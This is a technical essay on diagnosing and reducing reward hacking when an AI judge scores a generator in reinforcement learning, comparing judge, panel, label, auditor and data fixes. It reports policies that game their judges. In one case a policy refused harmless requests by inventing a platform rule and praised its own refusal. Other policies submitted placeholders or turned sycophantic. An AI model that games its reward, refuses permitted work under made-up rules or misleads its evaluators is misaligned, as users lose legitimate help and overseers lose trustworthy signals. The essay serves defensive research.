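### Pricing a cut

A more useful number is the *marginal effect*, the change in exploits that follows from a small change to either the generator or the judge now in use. Exposure makes it easy to calculate. If a training step has 256 answers, 4% of them show a pattern and the judge accepts the pattern 60% of the time, then the judge rewards 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6.1 exploits per step.

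Lowering propensity by one percentage point removes 1.5 of these, and lowering acceptance by one point removes only 0.1. This difference is not a strong reason to work on the generator, because one point is a quarter of the propensity but only a sixtieth of the acceptance rate. Halving either rate gives the same result, 3.1 per step.

In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a pattern was 1.92. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above that level, and 12 of those led to an exploit, while none of the other eight did. The team could lower exposure from 6.1 to below 1.92 by bringing acceptance alone under about 19%, propensity alone under about 1.3%, or both down to about 34% and 2.2%, respectively.

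Equal proportional cuts to propensity and acceptance have the same effect, so the choice between them depends on how much effort each takes. Suppose the first halving of acceptance takes 2 days and the second takes 8, because the easy faults in the judge's instructions are fixed first, while each halving of propensity takes 3 days. Suppose also that two halvings are enough, whether both are of acceptance, both are of propensity, or one is of each.

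| Plan | Days of work | Rewarded exploits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Halve acceptance twice | 10 | 1.5 |
| Halve propensity twice | 6 | 1.5 |
| Halve each once | 5 | 1.5 |

The most efficient plan at each point is to halve either the generator's or the judge's contribution, whichever takes less effort. That comparison should also count side effects, such as the correct answers that a stricter judge rejects or the useful examples that a data filter removes.

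Judge-side and generator-side cuts are only roughly equal in effect, because the judge's average acceptance rate also matters. If that average is 22%, training would discourage a pattern with 18% acceptance but still favour a rare one with 1.2% propensity and 60% acceptance. Weighting propensity by expected advantage gives a score of 0.037 before either cut, just below zero after the judge-side cut, and 0.011 after the generator-side cut. By this measure the judge-side cut is more effective, provided it doesn't also lower the average acceptance rate.

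The threshold of 1.92 is specific to that experiment, which used one small policy and runs of 300 steps. The study's fitted curve is approximately

onset step = 281 / exposure^1.03.

It puts onset near step 43 for an exposure of 6.1, near step 144 for 1.92 and near step 575 for 0.5. The last figure is extrapolated well beyond the data, but it suggests that the safe exposure level would be lower in a longer run. Patterns below the threshold weren't entirely safe even within 300 steps, since the rivals that later took over in three of the two-pattern runs had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46.

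### Paying for a judge that reasons

The obvious mitigation is a stronger judge, though even the best one in Wang's training runs ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it reasons before scoring, and running that judge took around 3,800 processor-hours per training run. They used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time took about six times as long.

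They also varied how much an 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with gold judge (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking, and those trained against the high-effort judge got the best scores from the gold judge. Two measures that take less compute did not prevent reward hacking. Giving a non-reasoning judge a scoring guide written by the gold judge raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, about the same as the high-effort judge's, but policies still learned to exploit it. Policies penalised for moving away from their starting behaviour also learned to exploit their judge.

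The good gold scores are weak evidence that the reasoning judge prevented exploits, because the best-scoring policy misled the gold judge. After about 1,000 steps, this Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a platform rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them did this. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers added instructions aimed at the trick. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

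The reasoning judge may have removed only the exploits the gold judge could detect and left the rest. To measure how much a reasoning judge helps, a team therefore needs gold labels from a different kind of source, such as a program or a person. The starting generator also mattered, as policies that began from two Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark.

### What another judge adds

Panels cost more with every member, and they can still fail, as Zhou's did. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, the reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed, as it had with one evaluator.

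Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a panel can help. Suppose *J* judges have errors of equal variance *σ*², with an average correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

*σ*²(1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*),

which is the same as for *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. In their test with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5. Working backwards gives a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

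Averaging judges' scores cancels the errors that the judges don't share, and disagreement between judges measures only those errors. If every judge gives an extra point to confident-sounding answers, the scores look the same as they would if those answers really were a point better, and only a gold label can reveal the error.

Search makes the shared errors more expensive. If a developer keeps the best-scoring of *K* answers, and the average error has variance *v* and no tails heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement from these errors is at most

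√(2*v* ln *K*).

Replacing one judge with four that are together worth 1.5 independent judges divides *v* by 1.5. The limit then returns to its old value if the number of drafts rises from *K* to *K*^1.5. Under these assumptions, a developer who adds three judges can choose among 64 drafts with the same limit that one judge gave for 16.

Afrin and Shihab also had five judges pick the best of 32 answers by a very small model to GSM8K problems. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (interval 0.3 to 5.8). When the judges' scores were simply averaged, the pick was correct on 10% of the test problems, and none of five other ways to use the panel was clearly better. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The panel therefore achieved roughly a tenth of the improvement possible with a perfect judge, but this fraction may be quite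 different for other generators because this one solved so few problems.

### A few correct answers

Ground truth is expensive, but a small amount may help a lot. In Rentschler and Roberts's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from gold labels. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The answers became repetitive and filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

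The researchers then put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for a random subset of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of problems were labelled this way and declined only slightly when 1% were.

So few labels may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "yes". If the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 0.0001 for a wrong answer, the reward is −9.2, whereas a probability close to 1 gives a reward of almost zero. A single labelled problem can therefore produce a much larger correction than the small gains available on unlabelled ones. A judge that gives only 0 or 1 might need more labels.

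The generator also couldn't tell which problems had labels. If a team can label only its easy problems, or only the maths, a policy could learn to answer those honestly and use its exploits only on the rest. The result comes from one model and one set of problems, so teams would be wise to test the 1% figure before relying on it.

### Side effects

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several measures on the same models and tracked usefulness alongside exploits. One of their tests measured *sycophancy*, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

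| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the start | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With several reward models averaged | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| With a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| With an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The panel reduced sycophancy more than the drift penalty did, but it lowered helpfulness by 12.3 points, compared with 9.1 for the penalty. The auditor removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy and lowered helpfulness by 0.6 points. It is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. Training then multiplies the reward by a power of that probability. Beigi and colleagues trained the auditor against a second policy that searched for exploits and tried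 to avoid detection.

They say that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, while the auditor monitors the policy throughout training. The comparison doesn't show this, because the auditor and the reward model were both frozen during the final training. A likelier reason for the auditor's lead is that the reward model's activity contains information missing from its single score. Among answers with equally high scores, the auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21.

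### Testing the judge before training

An audit takes much less compute than a failed run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the judge audits took about 12 hours on a small GPU, while the main training runs took about 175 hours on a much larger one. Measuring a policy's propensities took 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one run generates.

The audit also found a large difference between two judges from the same company. Qwen3.6-35B had one large weakness, for single symbols, but the newer and smaller Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 1.5% of problems. Even at the highest propensity in the study, its exposure would be below 0.17, so the researchers didn't do a training run with it. Their forecast is therefore untested, but few other measures seem likely to reduce exposure as much with as little effort as changing a model name.

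An audit covers only the patterns someone thought to include. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) added patterns to their audit during training. They trained a model to propose research ideas, and a judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper. At one point the model learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, compared its own completion with that abstract, and accepted the answer.

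The team tried more than fifty judge prompts and tested changes on 177 outputs from its training runs, labelled by seven experts. The first judge had a precision of 0.85, so 15% of the ideas it accepted were wrong. The final version, in which two models argue and a third decides, had a precision of 1.00. That figure is probably too high, because the team chose the judge by its results on the same 177 outputs. Even if the judge had accepted all 177 without an error, a true error rate of 1.7% would still be plausible. The next policy may also make mistakes that none of these outputs contain.

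### Changing what the generator produces

Cleaning the fine-tuning data lowers propensity before the judge scores any output. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, three policies trained on clean data never exploited the most vulnerable judge, while all three matching policies trained on seeded data did. In the worked example, a filter that caught 70% of the bad examples would cut propensity from 4% to 1.2%, if propensity falls in proportion to the number of bad examples. That wouldn't have been enough in Khalifa and colleagues' coding puzzle, where training data with 1.2% cheating examples led to cheating rates of 80–90%. Filters also miss patterns that nobody has recognised, and some policies find exploits without any examples.

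Choosing easier problems reduces the benefit of each accepted exploit without changing propensity or acceptance. But the original model already succeeded in 76% of its attempts at the study's easy problems, compared with 17% on the hard set, so it had less to learn from the easy ones.

A version that takes less effort drops only the problems that the policy never solves. Every accepted answer to such a problem is an exploit, so removing these problems loses little honest learning, at least early on. Finding them takes gold labels, because a team that relied on the judge's pass rate would mistake an exploited problem for an easy one. Easy problems can also make exploitation worse when the policy can exploit the judge while still doing the task, as Prime Intellect found with its hidden reward for using a word.

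Trained critics also change what reaches the judge, but in debate they helped only when the judge made good use of them.

### Stopping sooner

Ending training early takes almost no effort. Rentschler and Roberts note that it avoids the collapse but leaves the weakness in place for the next run. It is hard to know when to stop, because the judge's score keeps rising and accuracy on the training answers can also mislead. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the policy had begun to fool the judge before that accuracy peaked. Liu and colleagues' gold judge would not have helped either, since its scores rose fastest as the policy learned to deceive it. A few hundred held-out problems with reliable answers are a better guide, provided the policy never trains on them.

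A generator can also get a wrong proposal past a judge without any training, by trying again until one passes. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a rule for when to accept a proposal in such a loop. One of its applications is protein design, where the structure predictor ESMFold is the verifier and AlphaFold 3 is the check that takes more compute.

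The rule turns the verifier's recent scores into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. It needs past runs with gold labels. Let *L* be an estimate of how much more likely the scores are for a correct proposal than for a wrong one, and let *m* be the number of wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. Then

*E* = (*m* + 1) × *L*(current) / (*L*(current) + total of *L* over the *m* wrong proposals).

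In the simplest version, the loop accepts a proposal when *E* reaches 1/(*αγ*), where *α* is the highest acceptable chance that the first accepted proposal is wrong and *γ* is the fraction of *α* allotted to the round. With *α* at 10% and ten equal rounds, *E* must reach 100. Since *E* can never exceed *m* + 1, the team needs at least 99 labelled wrong proposals for each round. With fifty equal rounds, it needs at least 499 for each. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to relax the requirement, but each extra attempt still requires more evidence.

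The guarantee allows the generator to adapt to the verifier's feedback within a run, but it assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones. A team that changes either model therefore has to collect new labels.

### Why a fix moves the problem

Repairing the judge changes what the generator learns next. Suppose a team has measured three patterns and patches the judge against the first.

| Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure before patch | Exposure after patch |
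|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 60%, then 5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.5% | 85% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Third | 3% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The patch almost eliminates the worst exploit, but the second pattern is still above the threshold of 1.92. On the fitted curve, the patch delays the first onset only from about step 43 to about step 83. When researchers blocked a winning pattern in practice, the delays were even shorter. The best next step may be to work on the generator, since the second pattern is already rare and a modest data filter could bring it below the threshold.

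A stricter judge also makes the remaining exploits more valuable. If rejecting more ordinary wrong answers lowers its average acceptance rate from 22% to 15%, an accepted answer's advantage rises by about a quarter.

A false-positive rate for the judge, measured on the old generator's mistakes, no longer applies once the generator changes. An attribution is therefore valid only for the generator and judge that were tested, so the team has to repeat it after every repair.

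### A working order

1. Label a few hundred answers with a check that neither the judge nor the training process uses. Calculate the generator's accuracy and the judge's true- and false-positive rates. If the false-positive rate is low but many accepted answers are wrong, the generator is simply making too many mistakes, and better accuracy will help most.
2. Give the same wrong answers to other judges, including one that solves the task before it sees the answer. If that judge rejects them, work on the judge. If every judge accepts them, first check the gold labels, then look at the generator.
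3. Give the current judge wrong answers from a second generator, on the same questions. If they pass about as often, the judge is the likelier cause. If they rarely pass, look at the first generator or at what the two models share, such as a model family or a conversation history.
4. Before training, sample about 4,000 answers from the policy and sort them into patterns. Multiply each pattern's propensity by its acceptance rate and start with the highest exposure. Check patterns with very high acceptance even if they are rare, because they may take over later.
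5. For the top pattern, estimate what it would cost to halve each factor, including lost accuracy and wrongly rejected answers. Bad examples in the fine-tuning data usually make the generator's side cheaper. A fault that a new prompt, a reference answer or another model can fix makes the judge's side cheaper.
6. Make one change and run a short training test with held-out gold labels. Keep the old answers and the old judge, so that all four combinations of old and new remain available. Then measure the new pair from the beginning.
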